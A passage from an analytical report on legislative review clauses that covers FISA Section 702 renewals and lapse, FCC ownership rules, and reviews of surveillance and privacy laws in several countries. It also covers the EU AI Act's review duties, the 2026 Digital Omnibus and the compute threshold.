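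The FCC can also change its rules without a mandated review. On 6 August 2026 it repealed the rule that barred any company's television stations from reaching more than 39 percent of the country's households (FCC, 2026). Congress had removed that limit from the review cycle in 2004, so the FCC repealed it in a separate proceeding. The FCC argued that Congress had never withdrawn the agency's authority over ownership limits. One of the three commissioners dissented.

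Section 202(h) therefore only partly explains the changes made under it. The review duty created an occasion to change the rules and a right to sue, but an FCC majority that wanted looser rules could have proposed them without it.

### A surveillance law with an expiry date

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American phone, email and cloud companies without a separate court order for each target. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence draw up rules on whom the agencies may target and how they may search the results. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court then decides whether to approve the arrangement for up to a year.

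The agencies had about 350,000 targets in 2025. Because some of those people talk to Americans, the agencies collect Americans' messages too. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) can search the collection for a particular American without a warrant. Critics say this gets around the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. The government replies that searches usually come early in an investigation, before it could show a judge enough evidence to get a warrant.

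Congress passed Section 702 in July 2008 with an expiry date, and set a new one at each renewal.

| Deadline | Met? | Short extensions | Safeguards added | Powers widened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2012 | Yes, by a day | None | None | None |
| 31 December 2017 | No | One, of 19 days | Rules on searches, and a court order for some FBI access | None clearly |
| 31 December 2023 | No | One, to April 2024 | Many, mostly on FBI searches | More companies, drug trafficking and vetting of travellers |
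| 20 April 2026 | No | Two, to 30 April and 12 June | None | None |

### From a clean renewal to 56 changes

The 2012 renewal is the best evidence that an expiry date can force a vote without prompting much thought about the law. Congress extended the law for five years and changed nothing else. The Senate voted down amendments that would have required the government to disclose more about the law's effect on Americans. Six months later Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency, leaked documents describing surveillance under Section 702, and the public learned much of what those amendments were meant to reveal.

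The next renewal, signed in January 2018, required the Attorney General to adopt rules for searching the data. In some criminal investigations unrelated to national security, it also required the FBI to get a court order before reading the results of a search about an American. Congress also restricted "abouts" collection, the gathering of messages that mention a target but are neither to nor from that person, but let the government restart the practice by notifying Congress.

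By December 2023 two House committees had put forward rival bills, and Congress was considering a temporary extension in the annual defence bill, according to CSIS's *Reforming Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act*. The extension passed and gave Congress about three and a half more months. In April 2024 a proposal to require a warrant for searches about Americans failed in the House on a 212–212 tie. The Senate then approved the renewal shortly after its midnight deadline, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

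The 2024 law was the most thorough revision so far. CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* (2026) counts 56 changes. On the side of restraint, the Congressional Research Service lists these among others:

- FBI staff need approval from a supervisor or lawyer before searching for an American, and must write down why, except for the approval when a life may be at risk.
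- Searches about politicians or journalists need approval from the FBI's deputy director.
- The FBI may not search solely for evidence of a crime, with some exceptions.
- Agencies may not resume "abouts" collection.

The same law gave the government more power. It widened the definition of foreign intelligence to cover the international trade in drugs that cause overdose deaths. It let agencies use the data to vet any foreigner applying to travel to the United States. It also let the government demand help from almost any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, apart from places such as homes, hotels and restaurants. The government wanted this last change after losing a case in the surveillance courts over whether one company counted as a provider. Goitein (2026), a critic of the programme who works at the Brennan Center, a law institute that campaigns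 for civil liberties, told Congress that the definition of a provider covered "a dizzying range" of companies and organisations.

The expiry date therefore also gave the government a chance to seek new powers. Its supporters could add them to a bill that Congress was under pressure to pass, and critics could demand safeguards in return.

### Did the safeguards work?

The FBI's searches about Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to published figures reported in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The 2024 law deserves only part of the credit for the fall. The number had already roughly halved by 2023, after the FBI tightened its own procedures, and much of what Congress did was write those procedures into law, which made them harder to abandon.

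Goitein also argues that the true number may be much higher, because the FBI failed to track all its searches. In a fact sheet, Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee and a supporter of the programme, presents the changes as a remedy for the FBI's poor compliance record (Himes). A falling count is consistent with either view, and it does not show how many of the remaining searches were justified.

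### What the oversight boards contributed

No review clause tied these renewals to a report. The nearest equivalent came from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body that examines counterterrorism programmes.

The board was barely operating in 2012 and had published nothing on Section 702. Its first report on Section 702, in July 2014, found the core of the programme lawful and valuable and directed most of its recommendations to the agencies. Congress had that report in 2017, but it was more than three years old, and Congress still needed an extension.

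The second report came out in September 2023, three months before the deadline. The board recommended, by three votes to two, requiring the surveillance court's approval for search terms about Americans. Congress did not adopt this. The split made the proposal easier to resist, since both sides could cite board members who agreed with them.

The President's Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers to the White House, had more success. In July 2023 it recommended that the FBI lose its authority to search the data purely for evidence of ordinary crime, and the 2024 law included a ban of that kind. The proposal was much less demanding for the government than a warrant rule, and the board supported the programme. This fits the pattern Caygill found in the UK, where governments accepted committees' small requests far more readily than their large ones.

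In January 2025 President Trump removed the oversight board's three Democratic members, which left it without a quorum 15 months before the next deadline. Section 702 did not require Congress to wait for a report before voting.

In February 2025 a federal judge ruled that the government generally needs a warrant to search Section 702 data for information about a US citizen or permanent resident, according to the Congressional Research Service. The judge still let prosecutors use the evidence because the agents had reasonably believed they were acting lawfully. The ruling is one of the most important findings on these searches, but it resulted from a defendant's attempt to exclude that evidence, not from the renewal timetable.

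### The lapse of June 2026

The 2024 law was renewed for only two years, so the argument soon resumed. In April 2026 the House rejected both a five-year renewal and the 18-month one that Trump wanted, and Congress extended the law to the end of the month, New Hampshire Public Radio (2026) reported. On 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191. The bill added criminal penalties for abuses and newly required written statements from the FBI, according to ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026).

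The Senate did not take up that version in time. The next day, Congress instead passed another extension, to 12 June, which the House approved by 261 votes to 111 (Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026)). On 5 June a procedural vote on renewal failed in the Senate, where seven Republicans joined the Democrats (CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026)). The House failed to pass a further short extension on 11 June and left for recess (Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026)). Section 702 expired the next day.

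The final breakdown had much to do with personnel. Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a loyalist and mortgage official, to lead the Office of the Director of National Intelligence temporarily. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Democratic support for the law then collapsed. Members may reasonably refuse a power to someone they don't trust with it, but that is a judgement about who will use the law, which a review of how the law had worked would not have addressed.

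The surveillance continued after the expiry. Transition rules keep existing court approvals in force until they run out, and the surveillance court had renewed its approval on 17 March 2026, according to the Brennan Center. Collection can therefore continue until March 2027. Companies that refuse to cooperate risk fines of $250,000 a day, Michigan Public (2026) reported.

A similar gap tested such transition rules in 2008. The temporary law that preceded Section 702 expired that February, five months before its replacement passed, and Yahoo refused to comply with an order issued under it. The surveillance court ruled that the order was still valid. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that today's transition rules also keep companies protected from lawsuits when they comply.

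These rules prevent a sudden loss of intelligence, but they also remove much of the pressure that the expiry date was meant to create. Congress let the law lapse knowing that little would change for nine months.

After that, agencies would generally need a court order for each target and would have to show probable cause that the target was a foreign power or its agent. In June the Republican chairs of two Senate committees asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. The original programme also began on a president's order, when George W. Bush authorised surveillance without the court's approval after the attacks of September 2001. A new order could let the president claim, without Congress, a power that the expiry date was meant to bring back to Congress.

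### Who gains from delay

If the FCC does nothing, its ownership limits stay in force. Delay therefore helps people who support the limits, and broadcasters who want them changed have to pay for a lawsuit to get a decision. With Section 702, delay helps the critics, because the law lapses unless Congress acts and its supporters have to find the votes.

The critics used that advantage in 2026. Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator who has opposed renewing the law without major reform, told Sledge in November that he had never felt so close to real change. Democrats had won control of both chambers and would take over in January. Himes and Mark Warner, the leading Democrats on the intelligence committees, wanted to renew the law before then.

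Supporters hoped to restore Section 702 through the defence bill that Congress passes every year (Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). This would shift the advantage back to them, because a member who objected to the surveillance would have to vote against the whole defence bill. On 12 November, more than 25 civil society groups opposed the plan, writing that adding the renewal without adequate debate would be "a serious procedural and substantive failure", according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*. Intelligence officials warned that further delay would endanger lives at home and troops abroad. In early December, Congress had still not restored the law.

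The evidence is mixed on whether expiry dates make legislators reconsider laws. The Congressional Research Service notes that when Congress changed Section 702, it generally did so during a renewal. Without a deadline, the government would have had little reason to accept the limits of 2018 and 2024, since it already had the powers it most wanted. The expiry date therefore accounts for those limits to a fair degree, or at least for their timing. But the 2012 renewal changed nothing, much like the Patriot Act renewals that Molloy and colleagues criticised for resting on very little evaluation.

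After 2012, members of Congress knew more than before. They had Snowden's documents, two board reports, published court opinions and figures on FBI searches, and a sizeable group in both parties cared about the issue. Section 702 is also among the most disputed surveillance laws in the world. Expiry dates would probably be less effective for an obscure technical statute, which Congress might simply renew.

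## What separates the reviews that changed the law

Laws changed soonest after a review when ministers wanted or needed to legislate anyway. Having an independent or punctual reviewer made little difference to whether an amendment followed, although independent reviewers sometimes changed what the amendment said.

The table counts months from delivery of the report. No law required Anderson's 2023 review or the US oversight board's report, but the table includes them for comparison.

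| Law | Reviewer | Due | Delivered | Months to government response | Months to enactment | Attributable to the review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK emergency data law of 2014 (DRIPA) | David Anderson | Start of May 2015 | 6 May 2015 | Under 2, in Parliament | 19 | Largely, in its form |
| UK Investigatory Powers Act, section 260 | Home Office | May to November 2022 | February 2023 | None required | 14 | Little |
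| The same Act, voluntary review | Anderson | April 2023 | April 2023 | None required | 12 | In part |
| Australia, metadata retention | Parliamentary committee | April 2020 | October 2020 | 28 | 36, for one change to take effect | In part |
| Australia, Online Safety Act | Delia Rickard | January 2025 | October 2024 | 17 | 25 | In part |
| Canada, PIPEDA, first review | Parliamentary committee | 2006, with a year to report | May 2007 | 5 | 97 | In part |
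| Canada, PIPEDA, second review | Parliamentary committee | 2016, with a year to report | Early 2018 | First bill after about 33 | Not enacted | No |
| Japan, privacy law, second review | Privacy regulator | About every three years | January 2026 | 3, to a bill | 6 | Fines yes, consent rules doubtful |
| EU, GDPR, first review | European Commission | May 2020 | June 2020 | 37, to a proposal | 65, as a separate law | In part |
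| EU, GDPR, second review | European Commission | May 2024 | July 2024 | 16, to a proposal | Not enacted | No |
| EU, Data Retention Directive | European Commission | September 2010 | April 2011 | No proposal | Never; annulled after 36 | No |
| US media ownership rules, 2018 review | FCC | 2018 | December 2023 | None needed | At once, by the FCC | One change, which a court cancelled |
| US Section 702 | Oversight board | No legal duty | September 2023 | None required | 7 | Main proposal rejected |

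Seven of the 13 reviews contributed to a lasting amendment, but no review accounted for everything the legislature enacted. Outside the United States and Japan, most of the wait for a change in the law came after the reviewer had finished.

Seven out of 13 overstates the success rate, because researchers and journalists tend to write about reviews after which something happened. The Western Australian counts help correct for this, since about a third of the reviews due were missing and parliament made few of the changes its committees recommended. The table also omits reviews that apparently nobody held, which would add three rows for Canada alone.

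The same bias affects any explanation drawn from these cases. Reviews are easier to find when the government wanted to legislate, because that produces bills, debates and press coverage. Some ignored reviews of obscure laws may also have been independent, well argued and delivered on time.

### Independence and punctuality

The two mandated reviews that led soonest to new Acts were among the least independent. Japan's privacy regulator and the UK's Home Office each reviewed a law it was responsible for, and each could leave out proposals it did not want. The Canadian committees had no such stake in the law, but Parliament took eight years to act on their first report and still has not enacted the main proposal from their second report.

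Independence had more effect on the content of laws. In 2023 Anderson secured judicial approval, which the agencies had not proposed, for the new category of datasets. *The Independent Review of Terrorism Laws* (Anderson, 2014) describes an earlier example. The UK government wanted more civil courts to be able to hear secret evidence that one side could not see. Parliament's human rights committee had no access to the intelligence files, so it relied on Anderson, who read the secret material in seven cases. He agreed that a small number of cases justified the procedure, but argued that judges should decide when to use it. After the government lost some votes and made concessions, the law gave judges that decision.

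Members of Parliament cited Anderson's evidence 87 times in those debates. He was assessing his own influence, but a minister also told the House of Lords that Anderson had helped change the government's position.

Strong legal powers do not guarantee that kind of influence. Australia's Independent National Security Legislation Monitor can require witnesses to produce documents, and those who refuse face up to six months in prison. The UK's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation relies mostly on convention. Yet Blackbourn (2017), in *The UK's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism*, judged the British office more stable and its reports better than those of the second Australian Monitor. The Australian government had tried to abolish the Monitor's office in 2014 and twice left it vacant. The second Monitor's two annual reports ran to 11 and 24 pages, and neither evaluated the laws. The first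 Monitor's reports were thorough, but he complained in 2013 of "no apparent response" to his 21 recommendations from the previous year.

Whether a review was on time explains even less about whether the law changed. Canada's first privacy review began in the year it was due, but the resulting Act took 97 months. The second GDPR review was only two months late and did not lead to any amendment the Commission recommended in it.

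Lateness matters most when legislators have a fixed date for a decision. Canada's Anti-terrorism Act required a parliamentary review after three years, and two of its powers expired after five. Roach (2007), in *Better Late Than Never?*, found that Parliament debated those powers in February 2007 without the full review. According to IRPP's *Fixing the deficiencies in parliamentary review of anti-terrorism law*, neither of the committees involved influenced the debate. Anderson's 2015 report was only a few days late and reached the government the day before a general election, so the new ministers had it when they began work on a law to replace DRIPA.

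A review can also come too early. In 2014 Parliament let the Home Secretary remove British citizenship from some naturalised people even if this made them stateless. It required a review of the first year, during which nobody used the power. Anderson, the reviewer, recalls in *Shades of Independent Review* (2017) that his 17-page report could do little more than identify problems that might arise later.

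### A willing government and an available bill

Of the five explanations, the one that fits the most cases is that the government already wanted change. The Home Office had identified its preferred changes before it commissioned Anderson's review in 2023, and Japan's Cabinet wanted easier access to data. Australia's government had no similar wish to restrict access to metadata. It is harder to tell when that government began to support a duty of care, because the minister announced its support two weeks after Rickard reported.

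The reasoning here could be circular, since almost any government that passes an amendment can be said to have wanted it. The fair test is whether ministers supported the change before the reviewer recommended it. Japan's fines do not clearly pass this test, because the regulator had postponed them once and its expert panel was divided.

DRIPA does not fully fit the explanation either. Its expiry date meant that the government needed some replacement law, but Home Office officials advised Anderson to interpret his task narrowly because Parliament was unlikely to have time for a large bill. He instead recommended replacing the whole body of law on investigatory powers. By his account, Parliament enacted the overwhelming majority of his 125 recommendations. He did not ask the agencies to give up any power they already used, which must have made his recommendations easier to accept.

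Sometimes ministers need a decision because they cannot agree among themselves. In September 2014, Conservative and Liberal Democrat ministers disagreed about restoring a power to move terrorism suspects away from their home towns. They asked Anderson, who reported six days later. He supported the power, with limits, and proposed a stricter test for deciding whether someone was involved in terrorism. The government accepted all ten of his recommendations, though one or two only in part, and Parliament restored the power in 2015.

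Anderson observed that ministers had commissioned all five of his one-off reviews between 2014 and 2017 as a way out of political conflict. Reviewers seem to have the most influence over a law's content when a government has to act but has not decided how.

Whether a suitable bill was already under way also helps to explain the results, but mainly when ministers were ready to make the change. When Australia's government answered the metadata committee, it already had a bill before Parliament that could carry the record-keeping amendment. But Parliament also amended the Telecommunications Act on other occasions without repealing the provision that gave councils access to metadata. In Canada, four privacy bills died before becoming law.

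### Courts, scandals and elections

Outside pressure often determined when a government acted. A European court ruling led to DRIPA, which led to Anderson's review, and the FCC released its 2023 decision one day before an American court's deadline. Outside pressure explains Japan's fines less well, because the regulator's decision to revive them can't be traced to a single ruling or scandal.

The UK's port powers show how a scandal can revive existing recommendations. Police could detain travellers for up to nine hours without suspecting them of anything. Anderson twice called for a public consultation, and the Home Secretary agreed, but the changes that followed were modest. In August 2013 police at Heathrow detained David Miranda, who they thought was carrying documents leaked by Edward Snowden. Broadcasters asked Anderson to explain the power 16 times in one day, two parliamentary committees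 took up the issue, and the government's bill gained new amendments. By 2016, 13 of the 14 elements of the power that Anderson had wanted reconsidered in 2011 had changed. Courts and campaigners were also pressing for reform and deserve part of the credit.

Elections can do more than reviews to change a law. Between 2010 and 2012 the UK cut the maximum detention of terrorism suspects before charge from 28 days to 14, repealed a power to stop and search people without suspicion, and relaxed several other measures. In his 2014 article Anderson attributed these changes mainly to the manifestos of the two governing parties, and he attributed two of the five to European court judgments. He thought the law had followed "the popular will" rather than criticism from reviewers. His account is persuasive because he was a reviewer himself and had reason to give reviews more credit.

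But elections also ended two of Canada's privacy bills, and court rulings do not always lead to tighter laws. In January 2023 a tribunal ruled that MI5 had held data unlawfully, but the government later loosened the rules on some datasets.

### Are wider powers enacted faster than safeguards?

The British and Australian surveillance cases suggest that proposals to make surveillance powers easier to use are more likely to become law than proposals to limit them. The UK's 2024 Act mostly made powers easier to use, and Parliament passed it 14 months after receiving the Home Office's report. The Australian committee mainly wanted limits on access to metadata, and six years later only one of its 17 proposed amendments had definitely become law.

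Blackbourn and McGarrity (2016), in *The Dangers of Sunsets in National Security*, found a similar imbalance in one Australian law, which let ASIO question people under compulsion. The first Monitor made nine recommendations about the questioning power, six of which would have restricted it. By 2016 Parliament had implemented one of those six and two of the other three. The one restriction it adopted removed a power to use lethal force against someone trying to avoid custody under a questioning warrant.

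These numbers are too small to prove much. A random choice of three of the nine recommendations would include at least two of the three that did not restrict the power about 23 percent of the time. The count also leaves out anything Parliament adopted after 2016.

A comparison of two countries is even weaker evidence, because the cases differ in much more than direction. The Home Office proposed a limited set of amendments, while the Australian committee wanted changes that interfered with a larger planned reform. Caygill found that governments in the UK accept small requests more readily than large ones, so the size of the request could explain part of the difference.

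There are also counterexamples, which suggest that the best opportunity to add a safeguard may be a bill that gives the government something it wants. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 introduced judicial approval of surveillance warrants 19 months after Anderson recommended it, although it kept the minister's role and added a power to retain internet connection records. The 2024 Act also widened powers, but it added a judicial check that the agencies had not asked for.

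Research on counter-terrorism law generally supports the view that powers are hard to remove:

- Lynch (2012), in *The Impact of Post-Enactment Review on Anti-Terrorism Laws*, compared Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, and concluded that reviews often had "only muted success". He blamed weak institutions and the authority that national security laws quickly acquire.
- Blackbourn (2016), in *Do sunset clauses work?*, found that expiry dates in British and Australian terrorism laws rarely ended the powers.
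- John Ip, a law professor at the University of Auckland, considers such laws "difficult to ratchet back", according to Scoop's *Counterterrorism Watchdog Needed*.

Ip wants New Zealand to appoint an independent reviewer, as the UK, Australia and Ireland have done (University of Auckland, *Counterterrorism watchdog needed*, 2025). The Australian Monitor's history suggests that appointing one would not be enough on its own.

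The American evidence is less one-sided. Berman argued in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions* (2013) that expiry dates help governments pass excessive counter-terrorism laws but do not lead to later corrections. The 2012 renewal of Section 702 fits this argument, but the limits Congress added in 2018 and 2024 do not. However, the 2024 law also widened the programme.

This pattern may not extend to online safety or privacy laws. A government that adds safeguards to a surveillance law restricts its own agencies, while a duty of care or a privacy fine mainly restricts companies. Australia's online safety review led to stronger regulation in about two years.

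### Effects that a count of amendments misses

Some recommendations can be adopted without changing the law. For example, the UK Treasury promptly adopted all 12 of Anderson's early recommendations on its procedures for freezing terrorists' assets. He also commented on draft codes of practice, but he did so privately, so outsiders cannot trace his influence on them.

Courts can also use a review. More than 30 British cases between 2003 and 2014 referred to material published by the Independent Reviewer. When the European Court of Human Rights ruled against the UK's stop and search power, it relied extensively on reports by Anderson's predecessor, Alex Carlile, who had criticised the police for using the power too much. Parliament then repealed the power. Someone who only compared recommendations with amendments would credit the court and miss the reports that informed its judgment.

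Evidence from reviews can also protect a law from challenge. In 2011 a judge refused to hear a case against the port powers, partly because Carlile's annual reports had confirmed that they were needed. Anderson warned that a review can act "as a veil" and keep powers from other scrutiny. The University of Birmingham's *Research Findings*, from a project on UK counter-terrorism reviews, concluded that governments commission, publish and act on reviews largely when it suits them.

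Ministers can also keep a power in force while they wait for a review. In July 2010 the Home Secretary, Theresa May, wanted to cut the maximum detention before charge to 14 days, but she asked Parliament to renew the 28-day limit for six months so as not to pre-empt a review of counter-terrorism powers (Blackbourn, in *Accountability, Counter-Terrorism and Civil Liberties*). The 28-day limit lapsed in January 2011, so the delay was short.

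In Australia, Parliament put off the decision for much longer. The Monitor had reviewed ASIO's questioning and detention powers in 2012 and opposed the power to detain, which ASIO had never used. In 2014 Parliament extended the powers to September 2018 and ordered the next Monitor to review them, followed by a parliamentary committee. Blackbourn and McGarrity expected the two reviews to conflict, which would let Parliament choose whichever recommendations it preferred.

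New reviews can also displace others. In 2016 Anderson planned to examine the restrictions the UK places on terrorism suspects, including the relocation power that Parliament had restored the year before, but other reviews, including one the government commissioned on bulk surveillance, took up his time. By late 2017, nobody had published a review of those restrictions for almost three years.

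## Review clauses already written into AI laws

The EU amended its AI Act in July 2026, three years before the Act's first general review is due. By then the Commission had completed only one scheduled review, which was more than nine months late and came after negotiators had agreed on the one new ban its findings supported. Colorado also postponed and rewrote its AI law without waiting for a review of how it worked. California's first yearly review is due by 1 January 2027.

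### What Article 112 requires

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules start to apply in stages. Article 5 bans a few practices outright, such as social scoring. "High-risk" uses are legal but must meet requirements on matters such as data quality and documentation. Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment and border control. Annex I covers AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

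The European Commission's *Article 112* gives the text of the review clause, which contains seven separate duties, all of them for the Commission.

| What the Commission must examine | First due | Repeated | Must the report be public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lists of banned practices and high-risk uses | August 2025 | Every year | No |
| New areas for the high-risk list, transparency rules and supervision | 2 August 2028 | Every four years | No |
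| The powers and resources of the AI Office | 2 August 2028 | No | No |
| Standards for energy-efficient AI models | 2 August 2028 | Every four years | Yes |
| Voluntary codes of conduct | 2 August 2028 | Every three years | No |
| The Act as a whole, including whether the EU needs a new agency to enforce it | 2 August 2029 | Every four years | Yes |
| Enforcement of the Act | 2 August 2031 | No | No |

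The Commission may publish the other reports, but Article 112 does not require it to. As under the GDPR, it must propose amendments "if necessary" and decides for itself whether they are necessary. The AI Office, which must develop the method for the reviews, is part of the Commission, so when the Commission evaluates the Office in 2028, it will be judging one of its own departments.

The yearly review is tied to the Commission's delegated powers to change details of the Act. The Commission holds most of these powers for five years from August 2024, after which they renew automatically unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. If either objects, the yearly reviews end along with the powers. Section 702 in the United States, by contrast, lapses if Congress does nothing.

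### The first yearly review

The Commission missed the August 2025 deadline for its first assessment under the AI Act and later planned to finish it in April 2026, according to *AI Act’s bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (European Commission, 2026) reached the Council on 20 May. The Commission's two reports on the GDPR were only one and two months late.

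Most of the delay came after the Commission had gathered its evidence, which was of three kinds:

- National governments: officials discussed the lists at meetings in May and June 2025. Most of those present saw no need to change the bans, and many said the same about the high-risk list.
- A public consultation: it closed on 18 July 2025 with 547 responses. Slightly more than 10 percent proposed new bans, and around 20 percent wanted changes such as additional high-risk uses.
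- Reported incidents: officials sorted 3,791 incidents from a database run by the OECD, covering January 2024 to May 2025.

The consultation figures may overstate public satisfaction with the existing list, because the Commission counted everyone who skipped the relevant question as content with it. The questions were also part of a wider consultation on how to apply the high-risk rules, so many respondents may have taken part because of other topics.

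The Commission acknowledged that the incident data had limits. The database relies mostly on press coverage, its summaries are short, and many of the events happened outside Europe. Almost half the incidents fell outside the Act or under other EU laws, such as those on copyright. About 30 percent seemed relevant enough for closer study, and about two-thirds of those involved practices that were banned or might deserve to be. The newest incident was almost a year old when legislators received the analysis.

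The Commission applied a different test to each list. A new ban had to target a harmful practice that neither Article 5 nor other EU laws covered. A new high-risk use had to fall within one of the eight existing areas and pose at least as much risk as the uses already listed. The second test matters because the Commission can add a high-risk use by delegated act, while a new ban requires legislation.

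The report identified one "potential regulatory gap" but recommended no particular amendment to close it. The existing bans on manipulative AI did not cover systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual deepfakes of real people without their consent, because such systems do not manipulate the victims into doing anything.

The Commission put everything else on a list for monitoring. One government and several respondents were worried about chatbots that offer emotional support or companionship. The Commission replied that the most harmful ones might already be banned and that some counted as medical devices. It said most of the rest did not match any listed high-risk use. If they also fall outside all eight areas, the Commission cannot add them by delegated act, and its review of the areas is not due until 2028. The Commission also put off decisions on emotion recognition in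 migration control, AI in debt collection and political disinformation.

The governments had a good reason for calling changes premature. When the review was due in August 2025, the bans had applied for six months and the high-risk rules had not started. That reason was weaker by the time the report came out. The report said a fuller evaluation of the bans would be possible only after they had applied for at least a year, and they had already applied for more than 15 months, although authorities could not yet enforce them.

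The report schedules the next assessment for 2026 without naming a month. If the deadline is counted from the same anniversary as the first, the assessment was due in August, less than three months after the first one arrived. No second report seems to have appeared by early December.

### A ban agreed before the report arrived

In March 2026, the Commission told Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, that the existing bans did not cover sexual deepfakes. Bertuzzi reports that lawmakers and governments were by then pushing to add a ban to the Digital Omnibus on AI, a bill under negotiation. On 7 May they reached a political deal that included the ban, according to digitalGOV's *The European Commission has published an annual report on its review* (2026), a Portuguese government summary. The Commission delivered its report 13 days later.

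The new rule has applied since 2 December 2026, and the European Commission's *AI Act* lists it as the Act's ninth prohibition. It bars companies from selling systems meant to produce such material, as well as general image generators that can foreseeably produce it and lack reasonable safeguards. A user breaks the rule only if their purpose is to produce the material.

The report cannot have caused a ban that negotiators had already agreed. The review behind it may have helped a little, because the Commission's answer to Lagodinsky removed the argument that the Act already dealt with the problem. The law's preamble, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), mentions the duty to keep the bans under review but gives the widespread use of these systems since 2024 as the reason for the change. Legislators would very probably have acted even without Article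 112.

### How the omnibus changed the timetable

The Commission proposed the omnibus in November 2025, when its first yearly review was already three months overdue. Parliament voted on it on 16 June 2026, in a resolution titled *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The final regulation, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), is dated 8 July. It was in force by 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), which describes it as the first formal set of amendments to the Act. The companion bill on data protection was still being negotiated in the autumn.

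The omnibus took effect six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to start. It delayed the rules for the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

It did not change the dates in Article 112, so the Commission will have much less experience to draw on when it carries out the larger reviews.

| Time the rules will have applied | By the reviews due in August 2028 | By the general review due in August 2029 |
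|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, original timetable | 24 months | 36 months |
| Annex III uses, after the omnibus | 8 months | 20 months |
| AI in regulated products, original timetable | 12 months | 24 months |
| AI in regulated products, after the omnibus | None | 12 months |

For Annex III, the original timetable would have given the general review the three full years of data that the Commission's guidance calls for, but the new timetable gives it far less. In 2029 the Commission may well say it is too early for firm conclusions, as it did in its first GDPR report. The reviews due in 2028 must also report on the fines that member states have imposed, but there may be very few for breaching rules that will then be only eight months old.

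The omnibus also settled some questions before their scheduled reviews. Article 112 requires the Commission to evaluate by August 2028 whether the AI Office has enough power. The omnibus has already made the Office solely responsible for supervising most AI systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model, and for those built into the largest online platforms and search engines. In those cases, the Office can now inspect companies' premises and impose fines. The review may still be a useful check on the new powers, but it will come two years after the decision to grant them.

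### Missing standards and pressure to simplify

The official explanation for the delay is that the rules were not ready to use. Companies can show that a high-risk system complies by following harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the Commission asked for the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others were still in development.

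Many member states had also been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the Act. The Commission had not finished its guidelines on which systems count as high-risk when it delivered its report in May 2026. A company trying to comply that August would have had little guidance.

The Commission originally proposed tying the start of the high-risk rules to this preparatory work. The rules for Annex III would have started six months after it confirmed that standards and other support were available, and no later than 2 December 2027. Parliament and the Council chose the fixed date instead, so the rules will start then whether or not the standards are finished.

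Late standards explain the omnibus's new dates better than they explain its other changes. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support this. The omnibus also simplified paperwork for small and medium-sized companies and moved most rules on AI in machinery into a separate law. These changes came from complaints about costs and from the Commission's wider simplification programme, which also produced the data protection bill.

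Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes were "more cosmetic than real" and mainly provided more time. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that later dates don't fix this. This criticism fairly describes the postponement, but the new ban and the AI Office's powers are substantial changes.

None of this required a scheduled review. Missed deadlines had made the problems obvious, and the Commission had consulted companies separately. A review could not have assessed how the high-risk rules were working, because they had never applied.

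### The computing threshold

The Act's most adaptable review duty has no set date and concerns general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as chatbots. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" have extra obligations, including testing for dangerous capabilities. A model is presumed to pose this risk if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps, to train it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

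Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission "shall" amend the threshold by delegated act "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. This should be one of the fastest ways to update the Act, since it would not need a bill. Parliament and the Council would have three months to object, or six if either asked for more time, and the change would take effect if neither objected.

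The threshold was still 10^25 in the official text of 27 July 2026. The Commission had made reviewing it one of its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relies on press reports of an internal note. In April, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the figure reflected 2023 technology and that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

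This is hard to call a missed duty, because the Commission decides when a change is necessary. The wording also leaves the direction of the change open. If "state of the art" means the few most advanced models, the threshold should rise as developers use more computing power. But under Article 51, the Commission must also consider better algorithms, which let developers build an equally capable model with less computing power, and that could justify lowering the threshold. Companies also benefit from a threshold that rarely changes, since they plan training runs well in advance.

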